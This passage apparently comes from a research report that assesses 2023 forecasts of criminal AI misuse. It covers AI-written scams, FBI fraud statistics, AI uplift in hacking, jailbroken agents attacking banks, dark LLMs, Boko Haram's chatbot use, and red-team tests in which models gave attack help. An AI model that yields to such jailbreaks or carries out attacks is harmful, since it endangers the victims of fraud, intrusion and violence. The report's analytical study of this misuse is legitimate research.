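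Insiders described two obstacles to full automation: trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model, and senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff did the earlier work of finding victims and winning their trust, so automating that work could replace much of the workforce. Squire's simulated scams cost about 2.5 cents per payment, or roughly $18 for all 1,200 conversations. A real romance scam takes far longer, but if costs are anywhere near this low, trafficked labour will not stay cheaper for long.

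*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) describes a study by two universities and the security company Barracuda Networks that attributed more than 51 per cent of spam to AI. The estimate was only about 14 per cent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The researchers checked their detection tools against emails from before ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by people.

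These figures are shares, so AI could write half of all spam without any increase in the amount of spam. The study is good evidence that criminals use AI, and it suggests that they adopted it sooner for bulk mail than for carefully targeted fraud.

Europol's 2026 assessment also mentions scripts for fraudulent call centres and voice bots. The interviews with scam workers support its point that fraudsters rely on public models, since the workers used ChatGPT rather than a specially built criminal model.

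### The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center introduced a label for AI-related complaints in 2025. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the centre received 22,364 of them that year, with reported losses of $893 million. It received 1,008,597 complaints altogether, with losses of $20.877 billion. The shares are therefore:

- Complaints: 22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2 per cent
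- Losses: $893 million ÷ $20.877 billion = 4.3 per cent

Investment fraud accounts for about 71 per cent of the AI-related losses. Other types of fraud have much smaller totals:

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
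| Romance and other abuse of trust | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10 million | $216 million | 4.8% |

The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints and about $799 million of the losses, so some of these shares may be too low.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles losses, because investment frauds, which are unusually expensive, make up a larger share of the AI-related complaints. Among investment fraud complaints, the averages are much closer, at about $145,000 for those labeled AI-related and $119,000 overall.

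Victims can report AI use only if they notice or suspect it, and a well-written message gives them little reason to. They linked AI to $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI was involved. The gap would look the same if most of the frauds had involved no AI, but the interviews with scam workers make the FBI's explanation more convincing. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of the losses to cryptocurrency investment scams, run largely by criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. All 34 interviewees reported using ChatGPT in operations of this kind.

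But the label can also exaggerate the role of language models, because the FBI applies it to any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence. A complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from "AI trading" could get the label even if the fraudsters used no AI. The FBI's examples also include celebrity deepfakes and cloned voices, which need other kinds of software.

Even when a scammer used a chatbot, the victim might have lost the money without it. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they copied and pasted from prepared scripts, which doesn't require a chatbot. The $893 million therefore can't be treated as the losses chatbots caused, or as a minimum for those losses.

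### Cloned voices

In a "distress" scam, a caller pretends to be a relative in urgent trouble, and voice cloning lets the caller sound like that person. The FBI put reported losses from these scams at just over $5 million in 2025, about 0.6 per cent of all AI-related losses.

The true figure could be higher, because many people never report fraud, or lower, because some victims may blame AI when the caller was a person imitating the voice. Voice-cloning cases also provide little evidence about the 2023 prediction, which concerned written messages, because the cloned voice convinces the listener that a particular person is speaking, even if a language model wrote the words.

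*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested AI bots that telephoned volunteers and tried to get them to reveal sensitive information, which the researchers had given them for the experiment. Each successive group of volunteers received a stronger warning about revealing such information to strangers. The experiment can test whether warnings help, but it can't compare bots with human fraudsters because bots made all the calls.

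### Fraud before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so 2023 was the first full year in which fraudsters could use it. The FBI's totals cover several years on either side:

| Year | Reported losses | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
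| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses more than doubled from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, and doubled again from 2022 to 2025. Average growth slowed from about 57 per cent a year in the first period to about 27 per cent in the second. In dollars, the average yearly increase rose slightly, from around $3 billion to around $3.5 billion.

The totals show no obvious acceleration when chatbots arrived, but they do not rule out an effect, because growth might have slowed much more without chatbots. The totals also depend on people's willingness to complain and on other changes in crime. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion in 2025, more than half of all losses.

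Individual types of fraud provide a slightly better test. Business email compromise relies heavily on a convincing written message, so a model that writes good business English should help the fraudsters. Reported losses from it rose 3 per cent, from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025, while losses from investment fraud rose 89 per cent. The small rise in business email compromise losses counts against the idea that better writing quickly led to much more of this fraud, although companies may also have improved their defences.

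The figures for phishing itself are harder to interpret. Complaints about phishing and spoofing fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. The rise in losses could support the 2023 warning, but the fall in complaints could count against it.

Neither should rely much on these figures. Complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 during those two years, and from about 1 per cent of all phishing complaints to 25 per cent. A change in who reported phishing, or in how the FBI recorded it, seems more likely than such a complete change in whom phishers targeted. The figures also leave out some of the damage, because the centre gives each complaint only one crime type. If a phishing email leads to an investment fraud, the loss may appear under investment.

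### Verdict on quality, scale and loss

Europol was right that chatbots can write convincing phishing messages. Chatbot-written emails do far better than ordinary spam and about as well as a professional's, and one small trial suggests that chatbots may be better than briefly trained people at building trust. But Europol's specific claim was about fraudsters with only a basic grasp of English, and none of these experiments compared people with that level of English who had a chatbot with those who didn't. The best support for the claim comes from scam workers who used ChatGPT to write in languages they did not speak.

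The prediction is strongest on scale. Models greatly reduce the work of writing individual messages, and both spammers and scam operations have adopted them. This very likely lets some criminals contact more people, but the evidence on the work saved and on adoption is much better than the evidence on the total number of attempts.

Europol did not forecast how much money victims would lose, and nobody has shown that chatbots raised the total. They probably caused some additional loss, because they save labour and are widely used. The size of that loss is unknown, and the FBI's figure of 4.3 per cent is not an estimate of it.

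## Did chatbots turn unskilled people into capable hackers?

Unskilled people seem to have got little help with hacking from the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, and a good deal more from the AI agents of 2026. Europol correctly wrote in 2023 that people with little or no knowledge of programming could get a chatbot to write malicious code, but code is only one part of a break-in. The attacker also has to choose a target, find a weakness, get the code to work there, escape notice and turn the access into money. A chatbot can advise on all of this, but the user has to do it. An agent can run the commands itself, read the results and try again.

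### Experiments with people

Few researchers have measured how well people hack with and without a model. The best test so far is a randomised trial that RAND ran for UK AISI, in which 157 participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI tools. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder attacks, and most differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

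On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. The 18-point difference may be due to chance. If about half the participants were novices, the comparison involved roughly 40 people in each group, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 20 points either way. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because the model gave people enough basic knowledge or motivation to keep going.

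Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either. These figures exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would raise the AI group's average time, so AI could save any one person more time than it appears to.

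Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of that half had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help an ordinary customer would get. A criminal with a good jailbreak or an altered open-weight model might have lost less time.

Other studies differ on who benefits. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest that the training company Hack The Box held for 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. The AI teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks overall, and the elite ones up to 4.1 times more, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The contest was not a randomised trial, and "up to" describes the best result rather than the typical one.

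EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) covers reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code. Novices with AI understood programs as well as experts. But looking for vulnerabilities was the worst use of AI, because false alarms hurt trust and performance.

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one student who used an AI agent on hacking puzzles and compared her with 29 people who had tried the same puzzles. They concluded that the agent lowered the initial barrier by giving her an overview and a structure. The student was one of the two authors and had about six years' experience running computer systems, so the study is closer to a careful self-report than to a measurement of uplift.

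One possible explanation for most of these results is that a chatbot can quickly teach beginners the basics, but on hard problems it makes mistakes that only an expert notices. It would then help a beginner start an attack much more than finish one.

That explanation may already be out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June 2026, four weeks after RAND published the trial. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available that April. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. Participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers included no real knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

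Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is an inference, because they tested the agent rather than a new group of novices. It is a good inference about the challenges themselves, since the humans contributed so little, but a weaker one about crime, since the challenges were built to be solvable and nobody was defending the systems.

### Models on their own

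Because there have been so few trials, most of the evidence on hacking comes from tests of models working alone. UK AISI publishes many of these tests, and AI companies report similar ones in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024, a figure that later reached 50 per cent. At the earlier rate, a model would usually have failed when a beginner relied on it for such tasks.

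UK AISI also estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of task models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. The revision raises the implied growth in task length over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold.

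Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The institute has too few long tasks to find the model's limit.

UK AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* describes the first test in which a model completed a 32-step attack on one of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had beaten before. In these tests, the model starts with access to the network and nobody tries to stop it.

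These tests can partly stand in for an uplift study. If a model completes a task alone, its user needs almost no skill for that task, so the result is a lower limit on what the user and model can do together. A failure is less informative, because a person might have corrected the model. The tests also do not measure how often beginners would break in, what they would do when a defender noticed them, or whether they would make any money.

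They also provide little evidence about access. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview, and safeguards limit what ordinary customers can get from other models. These restrictions may not be effective for long. UK AISI found that open-weight models lagged frontier models on hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by less in early 2026. It did not know whether they would catch up as fast with the newest models.

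### Who broke in, and with how much help

It is always a matter of judgement whether a real attacker could have managed without the model, and this is easiest to judge when researchers can see what the attacker typed.

Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* describes a case from November 2026 that the security company SOCRadar reconstructed. A French-speaking hacker with little technical skill gave a jailbroken agent 1,801 orders in misspelled French over nine days. The agent wrote the attack tools and used them against more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. The hacker then left all his orders and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on an open server.

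He gave 200 orders a day, but he contributed persistence rather than knowledge, and he probably could not have done this alone. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) had described a similar case in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, in which a newcomer breached 14 companies and also left security holes in his own work. Such carelessness skews the record, because researchers are less likely to find a careful beginner's instructions.

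As early as August 2025, Anthropic reported that AI was lowering the barriers to sophisticated cybercrime. In one case, a developer used Claude to make several kinds of ransomware, which he sold for $400 to $1,200. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Anthropic believed that he depended on AI to make the ransomware. If so, the uplift was large, because he could not have built what he sold without it. But Anthropic was judging his ability from his use of Claude, and the prices are not evidence of how much damage his customers did.

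The other well-known case from that report was an extortion campaign that criminals carried out with Claude Code. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* puts the number of targets at 17 or more, including hospitals, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions. That many targets suggests that Claude Code saved the criminals a great deal of work, but it is weak evidence on whether they could have broken into any one of them unaided.

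Professional criminals needed less instruction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing large amounts of data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Such criminals were already stealing and selling data before they had agents. The agents made them faster and let them find their way around unfamiliar systems without studying them first.

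Google's threat researchers described a similar gain. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reported that a financially motivated attacker had used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of logins. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) appears to concern the same operation. Thieves have long stolen logins in bulk, so the new element was how little human work the theft required.

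Two more cases involve attackers whose skill is harder to judge. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used agents to breach more than 100 company websites for $50. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that in December Microsoft linked an AI attack tool to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder got into subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes. A skilled person could carry out a break-in like this without AI, but probably couldn't breach a hundred companies for $50.

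In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and gives it the highest possible risk score. The group's individual techniques were ordinary. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) points out that Claude was coordinating existing open-source tools, and cites a rebuttal suggesting that such attempts often failed. States already have skilled staff, and the group could presumably have hired people to run the same tools more slowly.

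Anthropic's 2026 report also describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents checked whether security products detected its malware and reworked the malware until the products no longer detected it. Spies have always replaced tools that defenders discovered, but doing so used to take time.

A third group falls between beginner and professional. Two of its members were computing undergraduates in China's Hunan province, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in one month. The students had some training, but they were doing what Anthropic would once have expected of a much larger team. The biggest gains may go to people like them, who know enough to direct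 an agent but couldn't do the work at that speed themselves.

Anthropic draws a broader conclusion. It writes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between states and individuals, and that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is an informed opinion about what such campaigns would have required without current AI, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable. Only one case involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that case concerned copying a model's abilities.

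The typical misuser looks less impressive in a larger sample. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds used Claude to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most were preparing attacks, and Anthropic did not necessarily know whether they carried them out.

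The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that year to 56 per cent in the second. The score combines the threat the user poses, the model's contribution and the observed or potential damage. Guru and colleagues say that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also found that technical skill accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score (a correlation of 0.28). An unskilled user could apparently pose a serious risk with Claude's help.

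A public database, *AI Hacking Incidents*, lists 289 attacks in which AI use was stated or credibly suspected between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. The shift towards agents is easy to see in it:

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The database counts published reports and includes deepfake fraud, so the totals don't show how many break-ins involved AI. Growing press interest could explain much of the increase. Only 57 of the 289 entries are based on reports from two or more independent publishers. The changing share is more persuasive than the totals, although journalists probably prefer stories in which the AI acted by itself.

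### Dark LLMs

Europol also thought in 2023 that dark LLMs might become a key criminal business. A seller could train an original model, rename a public one, or take the money and deliver nothing useful.

The early products were mostly renamed public models. *Malla* (2024) examined services on sale in nine underground marketplaces and forums between April and October 2023. WormGPT, the best known, cost €109 a month, and FraudGPT cost €90. Some of the cheaper ones were jailbreaks. The researchers obtained the source code of four services and found that they used three existing models. Hughes and colleagues report that the study covered 212 services, which ran on only eight backends.

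Hughes and colleagues did the most thorough study of how buyers judged dark LLMs. They drew 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI between November 2022 and December 2025 from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels, and read about 3,200 of these discussions closely. Forum members often talked about dark LLMs and asked for free access to them, but hardly ever reported success. The apparent developers of one famous product eventually wrote that it was an unrestricted chatbot based on a freely available model, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better.

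Interest in dark LLMs fell after early 2024, and people turned to jailbreaking mainstream models instead. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards work well enough to deter low-level criminals, even if a determined person can get around them.

They found that beginners in cybercrime can already get plenty of ready-made, tested scripts from forums. A chatbot that produces faulty code is less useful than those scripts to a person who cannot fix it. The forum members who did benefit could already program, and they used chatbots much as other programmers do, to save time on routine code. Warnings therefore exaggerate the uplift when they compare a beginner who has a chatbot with one who has no tools at all.

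*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divided discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark web forum, into six stages and reached a compatible result. Of more than 1,000 mentions of AI, only eight concerned carrying out the fraud or extracting the proceeds, and the first of these appeared 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Most of the discussion was about acquiring capabilities. The researchers found only partial support for the idea that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

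Security companies have described a boom in AI crime tools. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reported that the firm Halcyon had counted 38 posts about such tools in December and 1,486 in February, a 39-fold rise. Halcyon may well have seen something that Hughes and colleagues missed, because it looked at 77 Telegram channels as well as forums and markets, and they accept that criminals may have moved to such channels. But the rise in posts doesn't show how many tools were sold. Halcyon also found that bots now distribute these products automatically, and a bot can advertise the same product hundreds of times.

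The two accounts differ less on what is for sale. Most of the offers Halcyon found were jailbroken services or stolen accounts, with a stolen ChatGPT login starting at 10 cents. Hughes and colleagues also saw an active trade in accounts, and a growing number of scams offering fake access to Claude. Anthropic investigated one group whose customers thought they were buying cheap Claude access. The group gave them a different model and stole their login details.

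Europol was therefore right that criminals would sell access to language models. Criminals have found little use for a language model of their own, because a stolen or jailbroken account with a public one is better and cheaper. This access sells for 10 cents, so it is hard to call it a key criminal business.

Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to July 2026. Many forum members had begun to use Claude for coding that January, but mostly for ordinary software. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful without expertise. The researchers found no evidence that AI had disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime.

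This is hard to reconcile with Sperisen and colleagues' finding that an agent needs hardly any expert guidance. The discrepancy may arise partly because new tools take time to spread and people who succeed have little reason to say so on a public forum. A few unskilled people could also do a lot of damage while the average forum member is still struggling with his code. The study cannot rule that out, because it tested for changes in a whole community.

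### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Defenders also find flaws in software, and doing so is not a crime. UK AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in discovering vulnerabilities with recent models. Many people who report flaws want them fixed, so a longer list of known flaws may be a sign of better defence.

Some attackers have also made progress. In its own test environment, the Hunan group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a security product. But in forum discussions up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. Criminals often have easier ways to break in. Most intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with compromised login details.

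A rise in known flaws would therefore show little about crime without a count of how many attackers exploit. The exploited share should fall if AI only added trivial bugs that criminals ignore. If the share held steady as the list grew, attackers would be exploiting more flaws, whether or not they used AI.

Even a count of exploited flaws would not show how many victims there were, because an attacker might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. This evidence also doesn't test the NCSC's forecast that attackers would exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner.

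### The forecasts for beginners, professionals and states

The agencies' warnings about beginners came too early. Europol's 2023 statement that people without programming knowledge could obtain malicious code was true, but neither RAND's trial nor the forums suggest that many of them became capable hackers over the next two and a half years. By March 2025, Europol was writing that AI had "drastically reduced" the barriers to digital crime. That claim had some truth for fraud but was premature for hacking, where it became plausible only with the agents of 2026. The flaw in Europol's warnings is that they gave no dates, so the agency can claim to have been right in the end.

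In January 2024, the NCSC forecast in a table, but not in the accompanying text, that AI would help beginners make attack tools. Up to the forecast's deadline in January 2026, the text was more accurate for most people, though the ransomware developer was a notable exception. The table also showed no uplift for beginners in moving through a network after a break-in. That was reasonably accurate until late 2025, when Guru and colleagues began to see more low-skilled users attempting live operations, but it would be badly wrong as a description of late 2026.

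The NCSC underestimated how much AI would help professional criminals, though mainly after the forecast period ended. It expected AI to give organised crime groups minimal help with making tools and moving through networks, but the ShinyHunters affiliates got a great deal of help with network intrusions starting in December 2025. The agency's confident forecast that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks probably came true. The cases support it, but none of the counts measures how many attacks would have happened without AI.

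The NCSC's forecasts about states have a mixed record. The NCSC judged more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025, and *AI Hacking Incidents* lists no case from 2024 in which AI did any of the attack work. But the NCSC also expected AI to give highly capable states minimal uplift in moving through networks. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, two months before the forecast period ended, included the use of AI for this.

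In May 2025, the NCSC forecast that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. The forecast period has not ended, but people are still involved. In the operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, humans set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Europol's claim that criminals had begun to automate entire operations "with little or no human involvement" fits the login theft that Google reported, but most other cases were not yet that automated. The NCSC's forecast was weakest in expecting the people involved to be skilled, since the hacker who attacked European banks with 1,801 misspelled orders was involved throughout and had almost no skill.

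## Have chatbots helped people plan violent attacks?

People have used chatbots to plan violent attacks, and some of them believe the advice made a difference. Europol wrote in 2023 that chatbots could help people gather information that supports terrorism, and that someone who knew nothing about a type of crime could learn about it much faster. Evidence has since come from lists of plots, interviews with former fighters, and tests of what chatbots will answer. It is fairly clear from this evidence that attackers use chatbots, but much less clear how far they would have got without them.

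### Plots and attacks

*"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. The researchers analysed twelve plots in which attackers had help from chatbots. They excluded propaganda because they were studying how AI helps people prepare attacks.

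Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, has a longer list. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", and more than 70 deaths in those cases. The list is longer partly because it includes mass violence as well as terrorism and extremism. Nobody knows how many of the victims would have lived if the attackers had not had a chatbot.

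Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Attackers used the tools to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get interactive guidance.

Some increase in plots involving AI was almost inevitable. If attackers take up chatbots at the same rate as everyone else, more plots will involve AI even if the total number of plots stays the same. Broekaert and Clarke cite terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to buy. Chatbots fit this description well, so extremists would probably use them even if the benefit were small. The lists include only cases that involved AI, so they can't show whether attackers with chatbots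 succeed more often than attackers without them.

The cases differ greatly in what the chatbot contributed. On 1 January 2025, a serving special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, and the sheriff called this a "game-changer". OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him already public information, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activities. As a special forces soldier, he is also a poor example of someone who needed a chatbot to get started.

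In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They also charged a second man with supplying him with chemicals, a kind of help that no chatbot could give, even if its answers were useful.

*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a similar finding from Tech Against Terrorism, that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. This is closer to what Europol had in mind, but the finding concerns what the cell looked up, which it might have found elsewhere.

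Other attackers seem to have discussed their plans with a chatbot, which is different from learning a technique from it. According to a House Homeland Security Committee page, the suspected gunman in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed plans for a campus attack with ChatGPT. Police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the planning.

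A chatbot can also be part of a case without having helped much with the violence. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a 16-year-old who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025. It also mentions the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California, who used ChatGPT to make images of burning cities and asked it about legal responsibility for a fire. DW does not report that ChatGPT taught the teenager how to carry out the stabbing or the suspect how to start a fire.

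Failed attempts to get help are probably much less visible, because an attacker who gets a useless answer and gives up will rarely be recorded. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) mentions one exception, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. DW adds that security agencies often don't release details of how an attacker used AI, so even the known cases are hard to judge.

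### What former members of Boko Haram said

The most detailed account of an organised group concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions, one of them aligned with the Islamic State. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of both factions in summer 2025 and early 2026. Juelich published the results in July 2026 in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

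HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarizes her findings at length. Former members said the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other commercial chatbots before, during and after operations. They asked for help with explosives, malfunctioning weapons, captured equipment and battlefield tactics, and then for a review of what had gone wrong. Both factions had set up special AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they gave their questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who passed back the answers.

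Much of the knowledge came from abroad. Members of the Islamic State faction said that foreign operatives gave repeated training between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the AI units had five to 20 people and that the Islamic State supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. Chatbots sometimes refused requests, but commanders described the refusals as manageable.

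The group was paying for subscriptions and assigning staff to the work, a much bigger commitment than a few curious fighters trying chatbots on their phones. This suggests that its leaders thought the results were worth having. It is also good evidence against the older view that jihadists adopted AI slowly and used it mostly for propaganda. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, who said that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

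The evidence that AI made the attacks more effective is weaker. One former member said that explosions became bigger after the group consulted AI. Another said that the group used to send 200 fighters on an operation and had lost 60 of them, but learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Both could be right that AI was the cause, but losing 60 fighters would give a commander good reason to change tactics even without AI. The foreign trainers belonged to networks that had long passed on weapons skills and tactics, so a former fighter would also find it hard to separate the chatbot's contribution from the trainers'.

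Users can also be enthusiastic about bad advice. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how the Islamic State faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that fighters could jump over defensive trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. Yet the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

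Recalled testimony also has more general problems. People forget dates, repeat what they heard from others, and may want to exaggerate their old organisation's abilities or play down their own part in it. The 57 interviews were with 27 people, so they are not all independent accounts. But ASIS International notes that Juelich interviewed former commanders, who were in a better position to know than ordinary fighters. Former members of two rival factions also gave similar descriptions of the training and the AI units, which makes it unlikely that they all made them up.

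HSToday notes that the study does not measure exactly how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage from the study, about complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That passage is about several improvements combined, and interviews can't establish that the group would have failed without AI. ASIS International calls the results an "uplift", which it defines as better capabilities or outcomes without significantly more resources. That definition doesn't require comparing the group with a similar one that had no chatbot.

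The group's use of AI was also limited to conventional attacks. Some former members said Boko Haram had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but they described AI helping with the bombs, guns and raids that the group already specialised in. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treats the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack by terrorists using AI as a future event.

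Boko Haram was a deadly insurgency long before ChatGPT, so the interviews can't show whether chatbots make it easier for a beginner to enter terrorism. They are better evidence of what chatbots add for people who already have weapons, recruits and experience. Most of the use they describe dates from 2024, according to ASIS International. Models have become more capable since then, and the companies say their safeguards have improved, so it isn't clear whether the same commanders would get more or less help today.

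### Tests of what chatbots will answer

Several organisations have tested chatbots by posing as attackers and recording the answers. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist cases. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests, and about a third of the answers gave what the organisation calls "usable uplift". DW gives slightly different figures of more than 2,300 requests and 32 per cent usable answers.

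ICCT, and DW in the introduction to its article, wrongly report that a third of the *models* gave helpful responses, when the result was that a third of the *responses* were helpful. Those responses could have come from a third of the models, or from all of them some of the time.

The average also depends on which models the testers include. Two of the models that Tech Against Terrorism ranked were open-weight models with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If these two were among the 27 models, every model got the same number of requests, and all of their compliant answers counted as usable, leaving them out would lower the average from 32 to about 27 per cent. A real attacker can choose the model that complies most often, so neither average measures the chance that an attacker gets help.

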